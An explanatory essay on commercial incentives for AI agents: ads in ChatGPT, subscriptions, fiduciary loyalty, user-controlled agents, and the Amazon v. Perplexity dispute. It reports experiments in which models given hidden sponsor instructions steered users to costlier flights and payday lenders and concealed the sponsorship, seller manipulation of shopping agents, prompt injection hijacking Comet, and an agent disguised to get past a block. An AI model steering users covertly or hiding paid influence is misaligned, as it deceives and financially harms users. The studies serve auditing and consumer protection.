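An agent can fail Lena by keeping her longer than her goal requires, or by steering her towards whoever pays when something else would suit her better. People often confuse these two failures. If an agent steers her into an expensive licence in two minutes, a developer that tracks only session length will miss the failure. Banning advertising doesn't rule out the other failure, because an agent can spend six months on a search it could have finished in one without favouring any seller.

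| Source of income | What earns the developer more | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ads, paid per view | More answers with ads beside them | Keeping her longer |
| Ads, paid per click or sale | More clicks and purchases | Steering |
| Commission | Purchases from the sellers that pay most | Steering |
| Monthly subscription | More months before she cancels | Keeping her longer |
| Fee for each finished task | More tasks, finished sooner | Calling a task finished too early |
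| Contract with her employer | Renewal by the employer | Pleasing her manager |

Most large products combine several of these funding sources. The pressures also overlap a little, since a developer paid per view still gains when Lena talks about things that advertisers sell.

### Two tools for Lena

Suppose Lena needs software to analyse extreme values. Tool X is worth 8 to her, after subtracting its price, and pays the developer nothing. Tool Y is worth 6, and its maker pays the developer 5 for each sale. The agent ranks them like this:

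score = value to Lena + k × payment

The weight *k* sets how much the developer's income counts. Tool X scores 8 whatever *k* is, and tool Y scores 6 + 5*k*, so the agent recommends Y once *k* exceeds 0.4. Y is then a sponsored recommendation, meaning a suggestion whose presence, rank or wording a third party has paid for. Lena loses 2 points and probably never finds out, because Y is a decent tool and she has not seen X.

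A developer that keeps whichever version of the agent earns more in A/B tests can end up with an agent that behaves as if *k* were 0.5, even if nobody wrote *k* into a formula.

Sellers can make up for a small *k* by paying more, so only a *k* of zero makes the ranking independent of what they offer. At a *k* of 0.2, Y's maker can buy first place by paying more than 10. At 0.05, it would have to pay more than 40, which a firm selling expensive licences might well afford.

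Some designs for advertising in chatbots leave out the user's gains and losses. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) aims to maximise "social welfare", which it defines as the sum of what advertisers and the platform gain. If each sale of Y brings its maker 7 before the payment, the maker keeps 2 and the developer gets 5, so recommending Y scores 7 and recommending X scores nothing, with Lena's loss left out. Y would still win if her value were added to the sum, with a total of 13 against 8 for X. An agent that works for Lena therefore has to rank products only by their value to her.

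### The matchmaker's incentive

Now suppose that Lena pays $20 a month and no seller pays anything. The developer earns $20 if the agent finds her a statistician in the first month and she cancels, and $120 if the search takes six months. The developer no longer has a reason to steer her toward particular sellers, but it earns $100 more if she has to wait.

Dating services face the same problem, which Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) analyse mathematically in *Matchmaker Competition and Technology Provision*. A better matching method lets a service charge more, because people will pay for a good chance of meeting someone, but it also makes successful customers leave sooner. When the revenue lost from these earlier departures exceeds the gain from higher prices, the service earns more by matching people less well than it could. This result is theoretical and doesn't show whether any particular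 dating service does this.

Lena's behaviour could instead favour the quick service. If she gives up after two fruitless months, the slow service earns $40 instead of $120. If the agent succeeds quickly, she may return with another paper or tell her colleagues about it. The quick service earns as much as the six-month one if each success brings in five more paid months, from her or from people she tells. That seems unlikely for a service that only makes introductions, but it is much more plausible for a general agent, because Lena will soon need a flat or a conference booking. A general agent therefore has less reason to drag out any one task.

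The developer's incentives also depend on how Lena pays. If she paid $120 for a year in advance, the developer would earn the same whether the search took one month or six, and a short search would cost less to run. The incentive to prolong the search would return only as her renewal date approached. A $60 fee on success would encourage the developer to finish the search quickly, but also to introduce her to the first statistician likely to say yes.

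### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort". In January 2026 he confirmed that ads were coming to ChatGPT and cited the cost of running AI systems, Storyboard18 reported.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026) set out five principles, two of which address the two failures. To rule out steering, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would label ads and keep them separate. On keeping people longer, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalisation, and always offer a way to avoid ads.

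The ads began on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. People on the free plan can refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It gives advertisers only totals, such as total views and clicks.

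In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Trust is also weak evidence about steering, because people who can't tell a biased answer from an honest one may trust both equally.

ChatGPT advertisers first paid for views, at $60 per thousand, according to PPC Land. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool to American businesses of any size and dropped its $50,000 minimum, as Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on 18 August that ads would reach 31 European markets. By then, advertisers could target chosen groups of customers and have the system optimise for conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that most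 campaigns used payment per click or bidding for outcomes.

A company paid per view gains from a long conversation with many ads, while one paid for purchases may gain more from a short conversation that ends at a checkout. For a company paid for purchases, a promise not to optimise for time spent therefore doesn't cover the main risk.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents as a test on 16 September. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Digiday's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT ad format* describes this as a branded chat inside ChatGPT and lists the furniture retailer Wayfair among the companies trying it. The brand chooses the agent's information sources, such as a product list or a help centre, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*.

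This is not hidden steering, because the user has to click on a labelled ad first. But if Lena asks the agent sponsored by Y's maker whether a free package would be enough, she is asking a sales agent in the same app where she normally gets independent advice. That agent may have no information about the free package.

OpenAI has kept expanding the business since then. It added a visual format on 5 October (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries. OpenAI repeated its promise about answers in its February and August posts but not the one about time spent, although that omission doesn't amount to withdrawing it.

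Ads still bring in little money per user. At the end of August, they were earning $1 billion a year from a product with more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar each. But Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $100 billion a year by 2030. That would be $83 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI counted in October, nearly as much as the $96 price of a year of Go. Keeping answers independent will be much more expensive if OpenAI gets near that goal.

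Some of the growth could come from questions that don't look commercial. AdExchanger reported that an OpenAI executive said around 20% of questions show a direct intention to buy, and that someone who asks when to visit the Alps may be about to plan a trip. A hotel ad could be useful at that point, but showing one also means treating a question about weather as a chance to sell something.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta do

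By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises no ads beside conversations with Claude, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that users did not ask for. It gives the example of someone who says they have trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell.

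Anthropic argues that separating ads from answers would not be enough, because ads beside the conversation would still reward the company when users spend more time and return more often. It also argues that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it. ChatGPT's ads grew from a labelled box into sponsored conversations within eight months, which gives the second argument some support, although OpenAI says it still keeps ads separate from answers.

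But Anthropic's income comes from business contracts and subscriptions, and the matchmaker's incentive applies to subscriptions. Its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the contrast with ChatGPT. It accepts that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies could reasonably decide differently, and says it would explain why if it had to revisit the policy.

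Google sells ads in its AI search features, but said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). It brought ads to AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Brands can also place offers in the shopping comparisons of AI Mode, Google's conversational search (Seer Interactive, *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape*, 2026).

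Meta can earn from a conversation without showing an ad in it. In October 2025 the company announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads on its other services. If Lena asked Meta's assistant about statistics software, she could later see an ad for it on Instagram. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* reports that Meta also has a Business Agent, which companies can use to deal with their customers. Keeping ads out of the assistant's answers protects their wording, but the developer can still profit when Lena says more about what she might buy.

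### Models that have a sponsor

Models often do what a sponsor wants when the developer tells them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models play a travel-booking assistant. Each model was given an instruction, which the user would not normally see, saying that some of the airlines sponsored the site. It then had to help someone choose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200–1,500 and another for $500–700.

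The instruction only implied that the model should favour sponsors. Yet 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models with publicly available weights and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each test 100 times per model. The third row of the table covers only replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative.

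| What the user wants | What the model did | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flight | Recommended the expensive sponsored one | 47% | 53% |
| To book a particular unsponsored flight | Brought up the sponsored alternative | 42% | 45% |
| The same | Failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly | 72% | 69% |
| Help with a maths problem | Promoted a sponsor's study tool | 68% | 31% |
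| Help with money trouble | Promoted a payday lender | 96% | 100% |

The last row is the most worrying, because payday loans are short-term loans at very high interest and the user has just described being in financial distress. In the last two tests, though, the researchers explicitly instructed the model to "promote" the sponsors. They also counted any reply that named the products, even critically, although a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.

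Individual models varied widely around these averages. Phi-4-mini recommended the sponsored flight in 17% of trials and Qwen3.5-9B in 81%, so a developer's choice of model matters a great deal. With 100 trials, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

An audit can miss concealment if its grader sees text that the user does not. The language model that graded the answers could at first also read the tested model's private reasoning. When the word "sponsor" appeared there, the grader counted the user as informed about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was then 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

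The experiments gave models a sponsor's instruction, and they show that many models would readily follow one if a company broke a promise not to give it. OpenAI has made that promise, so the results don't show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers.

Users could hardly rely on noticing paid recommendations themselves. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which a chatbot wove personalised ads into its answers and participants struggled to spot them. A feed puts an ad in a separate box, but a sentence recommending a tool looks the same whether or not anyone has paid for it.

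People who suspect a problem can protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When users did this in the test, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI models. Lena could make this a standing request. But the test gave each model both flights to compare, and if her agent never looks for tool X, its table of statistics tools will leave it out. An agent that buys things in the background may not show her a table at all.

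### Sellers who go straight to the agent

Sellers can also steer an agent without paying its developer, by changing what the agent reads. A subscription gives Lena no protection against this.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a project by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which some agents act for customers and others act for businesses. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool found the right businesses. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as much of an advantage as quality. If Lena's agent asked five software firms for offers, it could choose the worst product because that firm replied first.

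The developer could reduce this bias by having the agent wait for all the offers and then read them in random order. Manipulation is harder to deal with. The simulation also tested whether businesses could trick the assistants, and according to a summary by Joshua Berkowitz, only a few models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, resisted every method.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI shopping agents choose products from mock online shop pages while varying details such as a product's position, price and labels. The agents tended to choose a product less often when it carried a "sponsored" tag, and more often when the shop endorsed it. A product's position on the page also affected their choices, in ways that differed between models. Sellers could win a substantial share of sales by making small changes to a product's description to suit the agent.

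Shopping agents' aversion to sponsored tags seems reassuring compared with the flight experiments. The results presumably differ because a shopping agent treats the tag as a fact about the product, while the travel assistant had an instruction from the company running it. But if agents avoid labelled ads, sellers have a reason to influence them without labels.

TIME magazine already creates articles for AI systems to read, including information that brands pay to have there, according to IPA, a trade body for advertising agencies. The search company Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material from influencing its models. If another agent summarises such an article for Lena, it may leave out the sponsorship label, and she may get a sponsored recommendation that neither she nor the agent's developer agreed to.

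### Must advertising corrupt the agent?

A common argument holds that an agent funded by advertising can't serve its user. It needs four premises:

1. The developer earns more when its ads perform better.
2. Some changes that improve the ads' performance make the agent worse for its user.
3. The people who train the agent and decide what to launch respond to that income.
4. Nothing else holds them back.

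The first is true almost by definition. Tools X and Y illustrate the second, and conversation may be unusually well suited to steering people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials that found AI models about as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour. Still, many changes help both sides. If OpenAI shows Lena a more relevant ad for a tool she needs, she and the advertiser both gain.

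The third premise matters most. A company can stop its advertising system from passing anything to the model that writes the answers, and OpenAI says its ads don't influence its answers. The company also has to keep advertising separate from decisions about which model to launch. A manager who compares models by total revenue will favour one that happens to mention products more often, even if no advertiser has influenced its answers. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company maintains this separation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't see how a company has trained its model, so they can't tell whether it has biased an answer towards a product.

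The fourth premise is false as it stands, because companies fear scandal, competitors offer products without ads, and the law sets some limits. The argument therefore shows only that advertising creates a permanent reward for biasing answers, which grows with the business, not that advertising *must* corrupt an agent. How much that reward matters depends on how strong those restraints are.

#### Labels and separation

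Lena can tell from a label which text someone has paid for, as long as that text is separate from the rest, but some proposals blend paid and unpaid text. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a design in which the developer marks sponsored material for the model, and the model writes one answer that combines it with everything else, including any disclaimer the rules require. The design also allows for training the model on whether users accept, ignore or reject the ad. Such training would reward ads that people accept because they don't recognise them as ads.

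An ad box below the answer, like the one in ChatGPT, is clearly better than this. But it can't show whether the answer above it is biased, and it is of little use when an agent buys the software itself and reports back afterwards.

#### Payment on results

Advertisers who pay only for purchases have less reason to show people irrelevant ads. But a purchase is the seller's goal, while Lena wants to finish her analysis. Y's maker pays the same 5 whether or not the tool helps her do that.

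Suppose the maker paid only if Lena said a month later that she was glad she bought Y. This would rule out useless products, but she might well be glad to have a tool worth 6, because she still doesn't know about the one worth 8. It would work better if every seller paid the same commission. The scores would then be 8 + 5*k* for X and 6 + 5*k* for Y, so X would win whatever *k* was. The agent would still be biased against free software, and against telling Lena that she doesn't need to buy anything.

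#### Reputation

A developer also risks losing users if they catch it steering them. Suppose one biased recommendation earns the developer $5, but Lena would cancel her $20-a-month subscription if she found out, and she would otherwise have kept it for another year. The developer then loses money on average if the chance that she finds out is above 5/240, or about 2%.

If a free user brings in only a dollar a year, the $5 is worth more than the user's future business, even if the user is certain to discover the bias. Reputation therefore protects paying users far better than free ones, unless a discovery becomes public and drives many people away at once. That is most likely when someone can demonstrate the bias, which a single user who sees one plausible recommendation can't do.

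#### Access for people who cannot pay

The best argument for advertising is that it funds agents for people who would otherwise have a worse one or none. OpenAI says its ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Suppose an ad-funded agent steers a doctoral student to tool Y once in every ten choices and to something as good as X the rest of the time. The student loses an average of 0.2 per choice compared with an agent worth 8, but can't afford that agent, so it would be odd to call the ad-funded one a bad deal.

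The trade-off is different when steering can do serious harm. People without much money are more likely to use the free version, and payday lenders want to reach them. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, giving health, mental health and politics as examples. Its examples do not include debt, although the company says it is careful about which advertisers it admits.

A company can fund free use without advertising. Anthropic offers a free version of Claude without ads and discounts for non-profit organisations, and it may add cheaper subscriptions or regional prices. Paying users and business customers cover the cost, which limits how much free use the company can afford to give away. OpenAI offers fewer free messages in exchange for no ads, which is a useful compromise because free use without ads has to be limited. A student who mostly asks for help with essays might keep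 the ads, then switch them off for the week when she has to choose a loan.

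## Loyalty to the user: duties, ownership and access

Lena's licence for tool Y is about to expire. She types "renew Y for another year" to her agent and steps away briefly. The renewal costs $300, and Y's maker pays the agent's developer $60 for it. The agent knows from her drafts that she uses Y for a single calculation, which tool X would do equally well for $100.

Loyalty means acting for the user's interests when they conflict with those of the agent's maker or its paying partners. People often take it for obedience, helpfulness or neutrality, but here each leads to a different action:

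| The agent is | Its aim | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | To follow the instruction | Renews Y for $300 |
| Helpful | To do the task well | Finds a discount code and renews Y for $270 |
| Neutral | To favour no seller | Lists Y, X and three other tools without recommending any |
| Loyal | To serve Lena even at its maker's expense | Tells her that X would save her $200 and that its developer earns $60 if she renews, then does what she decides |

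One could define helpfulness broadly enough to include mentioning X. If nobody paid a commission, a broadly helpful agent and a loyal one would behave the same way. Loyalty makes a difference only because telling Lena about X may cost the developer $60.

A neutral agent leaves Lena to work out something it could already tell her. A loyal agent may recommend a sponsor's product, as long as it would have recommended the product without the payment. But loyalty to the user doesn't justify wronging other people, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client doesn't justify lying to a court.

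### A legal duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users similar duties. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to give online companies sensitive information in order to use services they can hardly do without.
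2. The companies learn a great deal about their users, who can't see what happens to that information.
3. The companies encourage people to trust them.
4. The law already imposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on doctors and lawyers, whose clients depend on them in a similar way.
5. The law should therefore impose such duties on online companies, adapted to the service each one provides.

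The first three premises seem to fit an agent better than a feed. Lena has told her agent about her rejected papers, given it access to her calendar and let it write to strangers in her name. A human agent who did this work would normally owe her a duty of loyalty under agency law.

The fourth premise is weaker, because patients and clients usually expect a professional to work for them, while many online companies earn their money from advertisers. Balkin would therefore let companies keep making money from personal data but forbid them to use it to betray or manipulate the people who trusted them. But a duty lenient enough to permit targeted advertising might also permit the commission on Y, provided the developer mentions commissions somewhere in its terms.

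In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman argue that an organisation with fiduciary duties keeps them when it automates its work, so its designers have to build systems that comply. They also think a fiduciary duty can make up for the limits of consent, since people can't fully understand the complex systems they agree to use. In their procedure, designers understand the setting, identify whom the system serves, and work out what is in those people's best interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and take appropriate care.

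If Lena's university pays for her agent, the developer has to decide whether it works for her or for her head of department. Distinguishing loyalty from care also helps the developer choose a remedy when the agent fails her. An agent that hides X to earn a commission is disloyal, while one that never looked for X is careless. Lena loses $200 either way, but removing the commission wouldn't improve a poor search.

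Lina Khan and David Pozen raise the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If users' interests conflict with the company's main source of income, they argue, its directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Suppose a million users a year ask to renew Y, and half of them would switch to X if the agent told them about it. Loyalty to users would then cost the developer $30 million a year, which would presumably be against its shareholders' interests.

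Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. Once the law gives users a right to loyalty, shareholders have no claim to profits from disloyalty, just as they have no claim to profits from illegal dumping. Investment firms with shareholders also owe duties to their clients, so a company can owe duties to both.

This answers the legal difficulty but not the practical one, because the practice still earns $30 million. If regulators catch it only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $300 million to make the practice unprofitable. Khan and Pozen also worry that a vague duty would leave advertising-based businesses much as they are, while drawing attention away from stronger reforms such as limits on those businesses or on market power. That is a good reason to write the duty as specific rules, since "No payment may affect the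 order of recommendations" is much easier to enforce than "be loyal". Legislators can pass both kinds of reform, so the worry isn't a good reason to have no duty.

In the United States, Senator Brian Schatz proposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality in the Data Care Act of 2018, but Congress did not pass it. Developers could still accept such duties by contract. Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford University and Consumer Reports, is exploring what an agent would need to act loyally for consumers. Its work covers the law, tests of agents' behaviour, and technical standards, such as ways for an agent to prove that it has its user's permission. Consumer Reports is a sensible partner because it buys the products it reviews and takes no advertising from their makers. But a voluntary standard binds only the developers who adopt it, and a developer that earns $60 per renewal has a reason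 not to adopt it.

### Agents that users control

An alternative to requiring developers to be loyal is to try to remove their control over the decision. In *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose an agent that runs on the user's own device, stores her goals there and makes the final choice. Online services supply options but don't rank them for her.

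Suppose Lena has to travel to a conference in May. She can spend €300 and has to be home by Thursday for a hospital appointment. The agent would work like this:

1. It reads her calendar and notes on the phone and condenses them into a short description of the situation.
2. It plans the search and decides what each service needs to know. The rail company learns the route and the dates, but not the budget or the appointment.
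3. The service returns possible trains, with prices and reasons in a form that software can check.
4. On the phone, the agent removes trains that cost too much or arrive too late, and ranks the rest by her preferences. It asks her before buying anything.
5. It records how the trip went, for instance that she hated the six o'clock train, and uses this next time.

Keeping Lena's budget on her phone protects her money as well as her privacy, because a seller who knew that she would pay €300 could stop showing her the €220 ticket.

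The design also lets the agent combine information that no single platform has. For example, the rail company can't know about the hospital, which in turn can't know about the conference. Liu and colleagues expect platforms to continue keeping their own profiles of users, with a layer controlled by the user between the user and the platforms. Lena's agent could therefore bring her instructions to each platform, but it couldn't erase what the platform had already inferred about her.

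Zhang and colleagues propose a design but report no test of it. Two of them work for Huawei, which could gain if agents ran on its phones. Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless candid about what such an agent would still depend on.

An agent that runs on Lena's phone still depends on the company that trained its model. If that training was based on immediate approval, the model may flatter Lena as readily as it would from a data centre. Models small enough for a phone are also less capable than the largest ones, so a developer will be tempted to send hard tasks to the cloud, along with some of the private details. The agent also depends on the device maker, since the operating system determines which apps and notifications it can read. A phone company could give its own agent better access than a rival's.

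Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's provider can shape its default settings and influence which services it finds. Since most people keep the defaults, this gives the provider a lot of power. Zhang and colleagues therefore want users to be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, restrict sensitive actions, and move to another provider without losing their stored history.

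The agent also needs platforms that will sell to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest an exchange in which platforms open their booking systems, agents bring them customers who are ready to buy, and the two sides share revenue to make this worthwhile. This is realistic, but it could bring back the problem that ownership was supposed to solve. If the rail company pays for each booking and the coach company doesn't, whoever receives the payments has a reason to favour the train. The payments would have to go to Lena, or be the same from every seller.

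Software on a user's own computer can also serve someone else. In late November 2026, two users of Comet, a browser made by the search company Perplexity, filed a proposed class action. They claimed that Comet recorded the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched this collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. One had used it to research custody proceedings. The claims are unproven, and Perplexity had not responded when CNA reported them. If they are true, the switch did not give users the control it appeared to offer.

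### Re-ranking a feed from outside

A user-controlled agent can sometimes change a feed without the platform's permission, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They wrote a browser extension that worked without X's participation. It intercepted the user's X feed, had a language model assess the posts, and reordered them before the user saw them.

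The team recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and ran the experiment for ten days. The model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. In one trial, the extension moved these posts down the feed for a random group of participants, and in a parallel trial it moved them up. Comparison groups saw posts in X's original order.

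Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reducing the hostile material they saw made them about two points warmer than the comparison group, and increasing it made them about two points colder. The team detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Two points is a small change on this scale, though the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the American population.

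For a developer of recommender agents, the method matters more than the two points. It shows that software outside a platform can read a live feed, assess its contents and rearrange it quickly enough for people to use the rearranged feed for over a week. An agent could rearrange Lena's feed in the same way to suit her goals, moving the statistician's post above the quarrel.

The extension worked in a browser on a computer, but many people use social media mainly through phone apps, which are harder to alter. It could rearrange only posts that X supplied, so it couldn't have found a statistician whom X never put in the feed. The researchers rather than the participants chose what it demoted, and the same tool made some people's feelings towards their opponents worse. An outside ranker therefore needs to be loyal too, particularly if its user can't tell which posts it has moved.

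### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A platform can also try to block an outside agent. The most important dispute so far concerns Comet's assistant, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The technology blog Educated Guesswork explains that such an agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so users can bring it to a site even if the operator has built nothing for it and doesn't want it there.

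In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet assistant as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that Amazon blocked the assistant in August, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. Amazon sued a few days later.

Amazon's reasons go beyond wanting control of its shop:

- **Security and fraud.** Kaba cited reports that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack Comet, and that it had followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank details.
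- **Service.** He argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, for instance by failing to add an item to a delivery already on its way. An earlier Perplexity feature had ordered through accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult.
- **Cost.** Amazon had to trace the agent, build a block and then repeat the work.

Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app is a business that lists the restaurant's food under its own name, whereas Lena already has an Amazon account and wants help using it.

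Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) reported that Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying" and argued that Amazon cares more about showing ads and selling extras than about its customers. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quoted Perplexity as saying that an agent doesn't "have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Both companies have money at stake, and Semafor noted that Amazon was working on similar shopping tools. But the user's interest is real whatever Perplexity's motives. If Lena wants the cheapest suitable rain gauge, an agent that ignores sponsored listings may well serve her better than Amazon's own page.

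#### Who enters the shop

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts while the case went on. She found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

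On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who gains entry to a computer. He called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to decide who was using it. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers, so it was the user who gained entry, with the assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity, which Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

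The judges were also unimpressed by the evidence of harm. They called the claim of a worse shopping experience abstract, since customers had chosen to use the assistant and might blame it rather than Amazon. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Chesney had counted the hours that Amazon's staff spent detecting and blocking Comet, but those hours don't show that serving the agent would be expensive. The appeals court did not rule on those costs.

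This was a narrow victory for users. Smith wrote that the court was not creating general rules for AI agents, that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, and that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service. That last point could make the ruling work against users. If Lena is the one accessing Amazon's store, she may also be the one breaking its terms, and Amazon could presumably close her account.

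#### The dispute at the end of 2026

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

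Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed." Amazon claims that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history. But a customer who wants her own agent to choose might use one to avoid that personalisation.

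At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final ruling on whether Amazon may keep such agents out.

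Much of the conflict is over whether an agent should identify itself. Amazon has a fair case that it should, because a shop can't trace fraud or faulty orders to an agent it can't recognise. But Comet would have identified itself in a short line of text that browsers send to websites, and Amazon could have used that line to block it. As long as a platform may refuse every agent it recognises, an agent that identifies itself can lose access it would have kept by disguising itself.

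### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No general law in the European Union or the United States gives people a right to use an agent of their choice on any platform. Several laws cover parts of the problem, and the table lists the main ones.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms must explain how their recommenders work. Those with at least 45 million monthly EU users must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. | Small firms, and assistants that only talk to users privately |
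| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Companies must give people a machine-readable copy of the data they provided, if they process it by automated means under consent or a contract. | Conclusions that a company has drawn about a person |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated "gatekeepers" must give users, and third parties the users authorise, free and continuous access to their data. | All other companies, and any general right to act on the platform |
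| New York's AI companion law | Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to software. | Assistants that aren't companions |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, at least every three hours. | Adults, as far as breaks go, and bots used only for customer service or productivity |
| Washington State's companion chatbot law (from January 2027) | Operators must prevent manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. | Adults |

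Users in Europe have a right to a feed without profiling, but not to one that serves their goals. Lena, for example, can't demand a feed that ranks posts by their relevance to floods. A platform can comply by showing posts in chronological order, which in Facebook's experiment exposed users to more content from untrustworthy sources.

The portability rules would help Lena move to a new agent, but she might not be able to take her whole profile. She could take "Wants to submit in June" with her under data protection law because she said it herself. "Needs help only with extreme values" is partly the old agent's conclusion, and the agent's developer could argue that it doesn't have to hand that entry over. The gatekeeper rule is stronger because access is continuous, but it doesn't give an agent that can read all of Lena's past orders the right to place new ones.

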